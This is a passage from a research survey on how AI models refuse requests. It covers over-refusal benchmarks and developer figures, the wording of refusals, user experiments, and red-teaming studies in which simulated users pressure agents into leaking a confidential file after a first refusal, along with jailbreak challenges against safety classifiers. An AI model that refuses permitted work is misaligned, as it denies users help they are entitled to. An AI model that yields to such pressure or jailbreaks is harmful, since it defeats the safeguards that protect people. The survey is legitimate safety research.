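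Violations were generally more common for instructions to delay an emergency response or change medical device settings than for instructions to steal supplies or damage hospital equipment. An instruction to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine sounds like ordinary care, so a model that reacts mainly to alarming words would be unlikely to refuse it.

### New versions can refuse more or less

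The clearest change between versions in RefusalBench came with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 still refused every prompt they had refused, and it refused 23 more in most of its five attempts at each. Of these, 21 were in the benign tier. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals could not improve detection of those prompts, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

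Weidener and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8 to the test's public leaderboard. It refused 57% of benign prompts, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for Opus 4.6. They had to replace two of the three judge models for this run, so the comparison is less exact.

The increase in Opus 4.7's refusals resembles the way refusals spread to harmless prompts in training experiments, but a content filter could also explain it. When Weidener's team ran a follow-up test of Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the great majority of refusals were content-filter codes with no text from the model. If Anthropic had tightened the filter, the refusal rate could have risen without any change to the model's weights.

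In the robot test, newer models tended to have lower violation rates on harmful instructions. Nakao and Takemoto found a correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate for models released from January 2024 to April 2026. To check whether the safer models refused everything, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and across all 72 models, violations and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated (−0.10).

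Within some model families, however, the safer models, those with fewer violations, refused more harmless instructions. The correlation between violations and over-refusal was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Over-refusal did not consistently rise or fall over time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, more than most earlier Claude models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% and later Gemini models refused far fewer. Seven models per family is a small sample, and GPT-5.4, which judged the replies, was also one of the models tested.

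### Repeating the same prompts every two weeks

A developer can also change how a product behaves without giving the model a new name. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, an automated auditing system, to detect such changes, and used it to run their Wikipedia test. From July to September 2025, the test covered 3,121 pages on 421 social issues, in rounds about two weeks apart. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

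Refusal rates differ widely between topics, even though these averages are low. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests about topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, especially Joe Biden.

The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more willing to discuss social issues. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so for 5.2%. Without these refusals, the rates would be roughly

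- GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%
- GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

The difference almost disappears. This calculation is rough because length may not have been the real reason. Dai's team also left out replies that neither repeated the text nor openly declined. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed, so its lower rate may partly reflect a change in how it declined.

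### Unannounced shifts on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's rate did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no policy change on abortion.

These percentages look large because the dataset has at most ten pages per topic. The change on Israel amounts to about four pages. On abortion, GPT-5 newly refused two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", giving reasons such as "detailed medical instructions or dosages".

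Models can also answer the same prompt differently across attempts, so Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat the text in the other 12 attempts. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds.

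That last result shows how unreliable a single attempt can be. If a model refuses a page three times out of four, the regular test will still record an answer in about a quarter of rounds. The team concluded that abortion refusals probably did increase, but the size of the increase is uncertain because they had no comparable series of 100 attempts from before the jump.

### Why an outside audit cannot identify the cause

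Auditors who use a public interface see only the prompt, the reply and the date. The same change in replies could come from a newly trained model under an old name, a new filter, or hidden instructions that the developer adds to each request. A policy change could work through any of these. With so few pages per topic, chance could also produce some of the jumps.

GPT-5 explained its abortion refusals in sentences, which suggests that the model produced them, whereas an error code would suggest a filter. But either training or a hidden instruction may lead a model to write such sentences. The team separately tested OpenAI's public moderation tool, a safety classifier, and it did not flag more pages on Israel during the period. That classifier is therefore an unlikely cause, but OpenAI may use other filters.

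The timing of the shifts doesn't establish their cause either. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, and ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news when the Israel refusals rose. Dai and colleagues raise political pressure as a possibility but call their explanation of the abortion shift speculation. They tracked 52 groups of topics in several systems, so some jumps would coincide with a news story by chance. Researchers would need the developer's record of changes, or access to the model and its filters before and after the shift, to find the cause.

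### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of replies to requests that break its rules that contain nothing harmful, and a refusal rate for benign requests on potentially sensitive topics. *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The figures for Opus 4.5 and the benign-request refusal rate for Opus 4.1 come from *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card. The figures for the last two models in the table come from *Section 8*, an online summary of another card.

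| Model | Harmless replies to rule-breaking requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The rows do not form a clean trend because Anthropic changed the tests between cards. Comparing the last two models is more useful. Mythos Preview refused fewer benign requests than Opus 4.6, but it gave harmful replies to more than a quarter of rule-breaking requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview still replied harmlessly to nearly 98% of rule-breaking requests overall, so the overall rate does not show how often it failed in this category.

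Anthropic reports different over-refusal results for two of its newer models. It says that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but over-refused more. It says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, kept a high rate of harmless responses, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the API without them, so API tests may not reflect what app users experience.

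OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* describes a disallowed-content test that checks that a model does not comply with requests that violate company policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra produces more safe completions of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test requests came from real use and from people trying to elicit unsafe replies. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, based on requests it selected.

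Neither company's measure for harmful requests is a refusal rate, so a developer could replace flat refusals with safe completions without changing its published safety score.

### Test rates and what users meet

Estimates of over-refusal for the same model can differ almost fiftyfold, depending on the requests used. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of Anthropic's benign requests, 33.3% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and 33.5% of the harmless robot instructions. Rates near 0% or 100% make models hard to compare, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card includes harder sets of both benign and rule-breaking requests.

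The researchers or developers who build a test choose its prompts, so its results contain no information about how often users ask for such things. RefusalBench has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts, which few laboratories are likely to match. Suppose that 98% of a laboratory's requests resemble the benign prompts, 1% the borderline ones and 1% the dual-use ones. With the measured rates for each tier, the expected overall refusal rates would be

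- Grok 4.20: 0.98 × 3.0% + 0.01 × 54.0% + 0.01 × 81.7% ≈ 4.3%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 0.98 × 76.6% + 0.01 × 96.2% + 0.01 × 100.0% ≈ 77.0%

Opus refused about twice as often as Grok in the test, but in this laboratory it would refuse about 18 times as often.

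## How models word their refusals

The wording of a refusal affects how many users recognise it as one. Researchers can count how often each wording appears without recruiting users, so they can use wording as a first measure of how visible refusals are.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded the wording of the 3,200 replies. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm. Of these prompts, 132 came from the test set SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The study counts four models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, so only 12 of the 16 are distinct.

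### Coding action, reason and form

The coding has three layers. The first, the action, is whether the reply delivers all, part or none of the requested output, regardless of what it says it is doing. If a user asks for someone's private phone number and the model lists public contact numbers instead, the reply counts as non-compliance even if it never mentions declining.

The team then coded the reason, if any, that each non-compliant reply gave: a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or the harmful, illegal or improper nature of the request. If a reply gave several reasons, they counted the one closest to the refusing phrase. They did not count "As an AI" as a reason by itself.

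The last layer is form, which is explicit if the refusal directly negates the requested action, as in "I won't write that", and implicit otherwise. The team also recorded 11 optional features, including apologies, hedges, negative judgements of the request and offers of other help.

Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies, 77 of which were refusals. They agreed on every action and every reason, and their average kappa for the features of form was 0.953. This high agreement is less surprising because the coding scheme had already gone through three rounds of pilot coding, with discussion of disagreements after each. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set and matched the human labels for 95% of actions and 93.5% of reasons.

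GPT-5.5's kappa with the human labels was 0.925 for apologies but only 0.585 for "normative suggestions", which recommend a morally better course of action. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.5 on every apology, but their kappa for normative suggestions was 0.41. The apology counts are therefore reliable, but those for normative suggestions are less so. The overall pattern held when Li's team later sent 262 prompts, about half of them new, to 13 of the models. The rates for individual features of form differed from those in the first collection by 3.4 percentage points on average.

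### What the refusals contained

The models did not comply in 77% of replies, fully complied in 17% and partly complied in 4%. Non-compliance ranged from 95% for violent crimes to 47% for specialised advice. That last category has only ten prompts, so the 47% depends heavily on which ones the researchers drew.

Of the non-compliant replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and most of those were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 also usually gave no reason. These three models produced 390 of the 567 refusals that gave no reason. Excluding them, 9% of refusals gave no reason and 84% gave an ethical one. Policy reasons were most common in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 21% of its refusals.

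About 90% of the refusals were explicit and 10% were implicit. Users may miss fewer than 10%, because Li's team counted sentences such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it" as implicit, and few users would fail to recognise that as a refusal. Implicit refusals made up 22% to 34% of the total for the Qwen models and 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 10% or less for every other model.

The 90% figure also comes from mostly blatant prompts. Requests that mix legitimate and dangerous uses may produce more indirect replies. *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech* (de Keulenaar, 2025) compares how eight models answered 526 controversial questions from Reddit. It treats refusal as one of several ways to moderate a reply, alongside attempts to defuse the question.

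The model offered other help in 55% of refusals and supplied some in 39%. The second figure measures help better, because an offer can be as slight as asking whether the user needs anything else. That share rose from 7% for GPT-4o to 66% for GPT-5, which is consistent with OpenAI's adoption of safe-completion training for GPT-5, but fell to 39% for GPT-5.3.

### Why a refusal can feel like a judgement

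Li's team based their coding on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. One of its central ideas is "face", the self-image a person claims in front of others. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into the wish for approval and the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, since it rejects what the other person wants and blocks what they were about to do.

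People usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an explanation, which somewhat hurts their own image. They can also criticise the request, which hurts the requester's image instead. Saying "I don't know how" attributes the refusal to a shortcoming in the speaker, "I'm not allowed to" to an outside authority, and "that would be wrong" to the request, and so to the person who made it. *A closer look at explanations in refusals* (2026) similarly sorts the explanations of 100 Chinese university students by whether the cause lay within the speaker and whether the speaker could control it.

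By this standard the models did little to soften their refusals. None of the 16 used hedges, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the refusing phrase. In 13 of the models, 55% to 91% of refusals called the request or its purpose wrong, compared with 4% to 11% for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. This finding partly overlaps with the one about ethical reasons, because a reply that gives illegality as its reason for declining will often call the request illegal too. People asked how to stab someone might not apologise either, but the study has no human replies to the same prompts for comparison.

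Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language chatbots use to refuse "unsafe" requests. Many refusals open with regret but then become more charged, as the chatbot advises the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Zappavigna calls this moral regulation. On this account, a refusal also tells the user how they ought to think or behave, often in stock phrases that express values. This could make a refused category more noticeable, because the refusal comes with a statement about it.

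These judgements do not always suit the situation. Li and colleagues found that models expressed the most concern for users in replies about suicide and self-harm, yet about 40% of refusals there called the request or its purpose wrong. British clinical guidance, however, recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who self-harm. Expressions of concern can also carry a judgement. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was thinking of harming others. Li and colleagues counted this as empathy but argue that it may offend users by implying that they are ill.

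### The decline of apologies

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The table shows five of the six models compared, leaving out Claude Opus 3, the Anthropic model from early 2024.

| Model | Apologises | Calls the request wrong | Offers other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% | 4% |
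| GPT-5 | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 78% | 56% |

OpenAI's models used to refuse with a short apology, but now give a moral judgement and offer something else. Anthropic's models already gave moral judgements in 2024, and the main change since then is that they have mostly stopped apologising. The newest models from both developers rarely begin with the apology that Zappavigna describes, though they still make moral judgements.

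Apologies did not decline at every developer. The Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, never apologised when refusing, and the later Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals. The sample of three models per company shows a large change at OpenAI and Anthropic but provides little evidence about the industry as a whole.

Phrase lists are also more likely to miss refusals when models apologize less. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) detected refusals with a list of 12 phrases, three of which are apologies. One refusal by Claude Opus 4.6 in the data from Li's team begins "I'm not going to help with this." That sentence contains none of the 12 phrases, but it would match if "I'm sorry, but" came before it.

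### Whether developers intended the change

Li and colleagues cannot tell whether developers removed the apologies on purpose or lost them while training for something else. They had only the models' replies, which could look the same in either case. Finding out would require the developers' training data, reward rules or internal instructions.

Developers can certainly control the wording. Kim and Kim, for example, instructed a model to put every training refusal into a fixed form, with the refusal statement first and at least two sentences of reasons after it. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, made wording part of the reward in training. A grader model estimates how likely it is that a reply has certain features, such as a short apology or judgemental language. The reward for reply c to prompt p is

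total reward(p, c) = helpfulness score(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here φᵢ is mostly the grader's estimate for feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. For requests that called for a plain refusal, the ideal reply apologised briefly and said the model couldn't comply, without judgement. A reply that called the request "reprehensible" would rank lower.

GPT-4o's refusals fit this ideal closely, but OpenAI's later models moved away from it in both respects. OpenAI may have rewritten its rules, or the change may be a by-product of safe-completion training, which rewards safety and helpfulness and so does little to encourage apologies. Both explanations are speculative, because Mu and colleagues used a simplified example policy and do not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with it.

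The system prompt for Claude 3.5, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation, is more direct evidence of the company's intent. In the text quoted by a blog post on selfboot.cn (2024), Anthropic tells the model to decline without apologising and to avoid opening with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". However, Willison (2024) noted that Anthropic's published prompts applied only to its user-facing products. Li's team collected their replies through APIs, so this instruction cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 never apologised in their test. But it suggests that Anthropic regarded habitual apologies as a fault in 2024 and had a motive to train them away.

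Anthropic still adjusts the tone of refusals in its apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes an April 2026 instruction for Claude Opus 4.7 never to use bullet points when declining a task, because the extra care can "soften the blow". App users may therefore see gentler refusals than researchers who test the same model through the API.

Users may not lose much when refusals no longer include an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the words of an apology by echoing people and may not be the kind of agents that can apologise. Users might still find a reply less harsh if it includes "I'm sorry", whether or not it is sincere.

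### What a user can infer about the limit

Li's team suggests that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users change what they are doing, distrust the model or rephrase. The team coded text and did not measure anyone's reaction, so this is untested. To see why the reason might matter, suppose a user asks, "How can I find out where a woman I met online lives?"

| Kind of reply | Invented wording | What the user could infer |
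|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Something is off limits or beyond the model's abilities, but it is unclear what. |
| Policy reason | "My guidelines don't allow me to help locate private individuals." | The developer has a rule about finding private people, which probably applies however the user words the request. |
| Ethical reason | "Finding her home without her consent could put her in danger, so I won't help." | The limit depends on consent and danger, so a different situation might get an answer. |
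| Partial compliance | "Some addresses appear in public records, though many are out of date. You could also ask her." | There may be no limit, and this may be all the model knows. |

After the bare refusal, a user who wants to continue has to guess what to change. The ethical reason identifies a condition, the woman's consent. This helps a user with a legitimate purpose, such as returning lost property with her agreement, but it helps a user who is willing to lie about her consent just as much. The policy reason gives the user less to argue with, and a frustrated user may complain about the developer instead.

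Partial compliance makes the limit hardest to see. A user who takes the reply for an ordinary answer might leave satisfied, or ask for more detail without meaning to challenge a restriction. In experiments by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), people rated such replies much better than flat refusals, but the ratings don't show whether they noticed what was missing. If a product reroutes the request or silently alters the reply, the wording may contain no clue that it did so.

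The stated reason can also be wrong. Dai and colleagues suspected this of refusals in their Wikipedia test that cited the length of a passage. A user who believed this explanation would shorten the passage and try again, and might well get the same refusal.

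## What red-teaming shows about repeated attempts

In red-teaming, people try to get past a model's limits, often because developers pay them or offer prizes, and researchers build programs that try to do the same. Most of the tests described so far record a model's response to a single request. Red-teamers keep trying after a refusal, so their results can show whether the model continues to refuse.

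### Failures after a first refusal

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents, which can use software tools as well as write replies. In one task, the agent handles a confidential finance report that policy forbids sending outside the company without a current approval. A second program plays a user who wants the report sent anyway. It reads each of the agent's responses before writing its next message, and it can keep pressing after a refusal. The test has 35 scenarios in seven areas of work, including finance, customer service and software operations, and produced more than 2,500 runs averaging 14.7 turns.

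Asif's team judged the runs largely by what the agent did. If the agent sent the file, the run counted as unsafe, even if its reply sounded cautious. When the team judged by the final reply alone, they missed 22% of the runs that the full procedure labelled unsafe. Refusal detectors that read only text would have a similar problem with agents.

The paper's measure of whether refusals last is the post-refusal failure rate:

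post-refusal failure rate = runs that refuse at first and later comply unsafely ÷ runs that refuse at first

The table gives results for seven of the models, counting only runs in which the user program wanted something forbidden.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused, then complied unsafely | Post-refusal failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 16% | 52% |
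| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 4% | 5% |

The middle column is a share of all runs, and the last column is a share of first refusals. Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of runs and later complied in 8% of those, or about 6% of all runs. Mistral Large 3 complied after 60% of its first refusals, but it refused so rarely that these failures made up only 12% of its runs. Most of its unsafe runs contained no initial refusal.

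Ranking the 13 models in Asif and colleagues' data by how often they refused at first gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how rarely they gave way afterwards, with only two neighbouring models swapped. In this data, the frequency of first refusals therefore comes close to predicting whether they last, although Asif and colleagues argue that it is not enough.

The figures for the strongest models need caution because some are inconsistent. The paper reports that 4% of Opus 4.6's runs ended unsafely, but that 6% began with a refusal and ended unsafely. The three GPT-5.6 models have the same mismatch. On harmless tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% and over-refused 10%, although each run should have only one outcome. The paper calls its findings preliminary and does not explain these discrepancies. They are too small to account for the gap between 8% and 47%, but they make a difference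 between 5% and 8% hard to interpret.

### Continuing a conversation and starting a new one

After a refusal, a user can continue the conversation or start a new one. Asif's team tested both by comparing runs cut off after one turn with full runs, and by running the same set-up (one scenario combined with one kind of attack) ten times from the beginning.

| Model | Unsafe within one turn | Unsafe by the end of a full run | Set-ups that failed in one run | Set-ups that failed at least once in ten runs |
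|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 41% | 42% | 75% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 58% | 59% | 87% |

A test that stopped after the first turn would have missed most of the failures. The extra turns alone do not explain the increase, because unsafe runs fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Opus 4.6 when the user program could not see the agent's responses. Many of the failures therefore depended on the program reacting to those responses, which fits the argument that visible safeguards are easier to probe.

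Starting again helped the attacker less than one might expect. If every set-up had the same 5% chance of failing in each run, the share that failed at least once in ten runs would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

For Opus 4.6, the measured share was 18%. Its failures were concentrated in certain set-ups, and in the others it usually behaved safely every time. The earlier invented example of retries assumed a constant probability of refusal, which is therefore too simple even for repeated runs of one task.

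These results come from tests of agents with office tools, in which a program pursued a forbidden goal. A person asking a chatbot for information may word requests less skilfully than the program but try approaches that it did not.

### Human testers and preference training

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) examined whether training makes models harder to break. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The workers held 38,961 conversations, mostly of one to four turns. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to models of three sizes, with or without safety measures, and did not tell them which model they had.

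Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, the worst reply in a conversation was less harmful on average in larger models, according to an automatic harmlessness score. The score did not improve with size for models without preference training. However, the preference training had directly rewarded high scores on this same measure, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

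The workers' own ratings of their success are more independent, but they are noisy and showed no clear trend with model size. When three other people rated a sample of the conversations, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure.

The system that was hardest to break generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful, with no additional training of the chat model. Ganguli and colleagues thought that it often avoided harm by being evasive. A low success rate for attackers is therefore easier to interpret alongside how often the system refuses ordinary requests.

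### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In a prize programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most questions in a domain. Nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

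In automated tests, an updated version of the classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same chat model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In a public challenge in February 2025, however, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

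Sharma's team also replayed a sample of prompts from the prize programme to see what each layer contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model without harmlessness training, about 14% against a model with it, and 0.5% once both classifiers were added. The small difference between the first two rates is weak evidence that the training does little, because participants had written the prompts for a system with classifiers, and most of the prompts got nothing harmful even from the model without the training.

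Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a new generation of classifiers over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The previous generation had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000. An improvement is therefore plausible, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence of how large it is.

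The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison with their own version of the previous generation, which refused 0.073%, making the drop about a third. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system correctly flagged, so it is not purely a rate of over-refusal.

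A lower rate of false alarms in one system does not necessarily carry over to later products. Anthropic says that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The company accepts that they will block some harmless uses and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

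### Why these attempts do not measure demand

In Cunningham's comparison, the stronger system received less than a third as many attempts as the older one. The company commissioned different amounts of testing for each system, so this difference isn't evidence that better safeguards discourage people.

Ganguli's team likewise collected 17,739 conversations with one large model and 3,081 with the preference-trained model of the same size, because they needed more data from the first to train their scoring model. Some of their workers also reused templates to finish more paid tasks. In both studies, the number of attempts reflects budgets, research needs and pay.

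Red-teamers also deliberately request content that models are trained to refuse. They have no reason to drop the subject after a refusal, and they may be paid if they succeed. In the prize programme, Sharma's team counted participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so the 183 active participants could not include anyone who gave up after one refusal.

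The turnout for Anthropic's public challenge is better evidence that a public contest attracts people than that people want to learn about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 13,960 users and more than 800,000 chats, which looks closer to spontaneous interest, but it had invited people to break the system and added cash prizes two days after the start.

Red-teaming can estimate how likely a model is to refuse again, which is one of the two probabilities in the earlier retry calculation. It can't estimate the other, how likely an ordinary user is to try again, because in these tests the instructions or the program largely determine whether attempts continue. If a hypothetical 10% of ordinary users persisted after a refusal from Claude Haiku 4.5, and did so as effectively as the BLINDSPOT program, the 47% failure rate would mean that the model eventually complied after about 5% of first refusals.

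### What a test of demand would need

A study of demand would need ordinary users who use the product for their own reasons. The developer would randomly assign them to two versions of one model that differ only in refusal training for a single category. Both groups would need the same filters and the same instructions to the model. Giving the control group full answers about weapons would be unacceptable, but a developer could choose a category where either policy is defensible, such as a contested political topic.

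The main outcome would be the number of attempts per user, including those the model answers. Researchers would have to identify attempts from the requests alone, with the same classifier in both groups, because a count of refusals would rise with the refusal rate. They would also need to separate retries from new requests on later days. Repeated rewording straight after a refusal shows persistence. An increase in people asking about the topic for the first time would be evidence that the restriction had increased interest.

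Refused users might take the question to a search engine or another chatbot. Attempts in the product would then fall while demand stayed the same, so the study would have to follow at least some users elsewhere, with their consent, for several weeks. People in the other group may also become curious if they see complaints posted by the refusal group, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning whole regions or organisations to one group or the other would reduce this problem.

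Such a study would have to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of users in the two groups who make at least one attempt in a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If refusal training raised the share from 1.0% to 1.2%, detecting the change would take about 43,000 users per group, and more if the researchers assigned whole regions instead of individual users. A large developer has that many users, but an outside research team would probably need the developer's cooperation.

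## How people judge refusals in experiments, interviews and votes

In most experiments on how people judge refusals, participants rate several replies that the researchers prepared in advance. The ratings are evidence of how people react to a given refusal. Because nobody retrains a model, they don't show how many refusals a change in training would produce.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two experiments, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests restricted by policy. Participants found the plainest style, a brief refusal with no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated a "diverting" style, which steers the user towards something else.

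### Five kinds of reply to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added two replies that do not openly refuse. Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two ready-made questions and rated each reply on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings.

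The questions were neutral, and the researchers assigned the motives. One question was how to make a fire without matches. With the harmless motive, the participant was preparing for a camping trip, and with the malicious one, the participant might need to burn evidence of a crime. GPT-4o had written five replies to each question:

- a full answer
- partial compliance, which gives general information and does not mention holding anything back
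- a redirection, which openly declines and offers something related
- a refusal with a reason
- a direct refusal without one

The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, worked out from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Reply | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Frustration | Transparency | Would keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
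| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The type of reply changed satisfaction by at least three points, while the motive changed it by at most 0.7. Similarly, when participants judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the type of reply accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings and the motive for 0.04%.

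Zheng's team reports that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. That figure compares how much worse participants rated each response than a full answer. Direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41, which is 59% less. Frustration itself was 5.2 with direct refusal and 3.4 with partial compliance, about a third lower.

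Redirection did no better than a refusal with a reason, although Wester's participants had generally liked the diverting style. The two teams used different requests and wordings, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### How much the motive mattered

The data do not support another conclusion by Zheng and colleagues, that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. Half of the participants met refusals only when their motive was malicious, and the other half only when it was harmless. The regression included the reply, the motive and the participant's group, but the reply and the motive together determine the group. The regression therefore cannot separate their effects, and the individual coefficients behind the conclusion have no clear meaning.

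The averages for each combination of reply and motive do not have this problem, and they suggest the opposite. Participants with a malicious motive were more satisfied with a direct refusal than those with a harmless one (2.4 versus 1.7), and slightly less satisfied with a full answer. These shifts largely cancel out when all replies are averaged, which is one reason motive appears irrelevant overall. Participants did make some allowance for justified refusals, but it was small compared with their wish for an answer.

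Participants preferred full answers even when the user had a malicious motive, but the questions included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. The researchers had checked that no reply contained anything harmful. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse to explain vaccines, even to someone drafting a speech against them. The result therefore provides no evidence that people want chatbots to give dangerous instructions.

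The role-play may have raised these ratings further. Participants rated, among other things, how helpful the reply was in addressing the stated motive, so someone playing an arsonist could accurately rate a full answer as helpful. Nobody could check whether participants stayed in the role. Someone who really wanted to burn evidence might react to a refusal differently from a paid volunteer pretending to.

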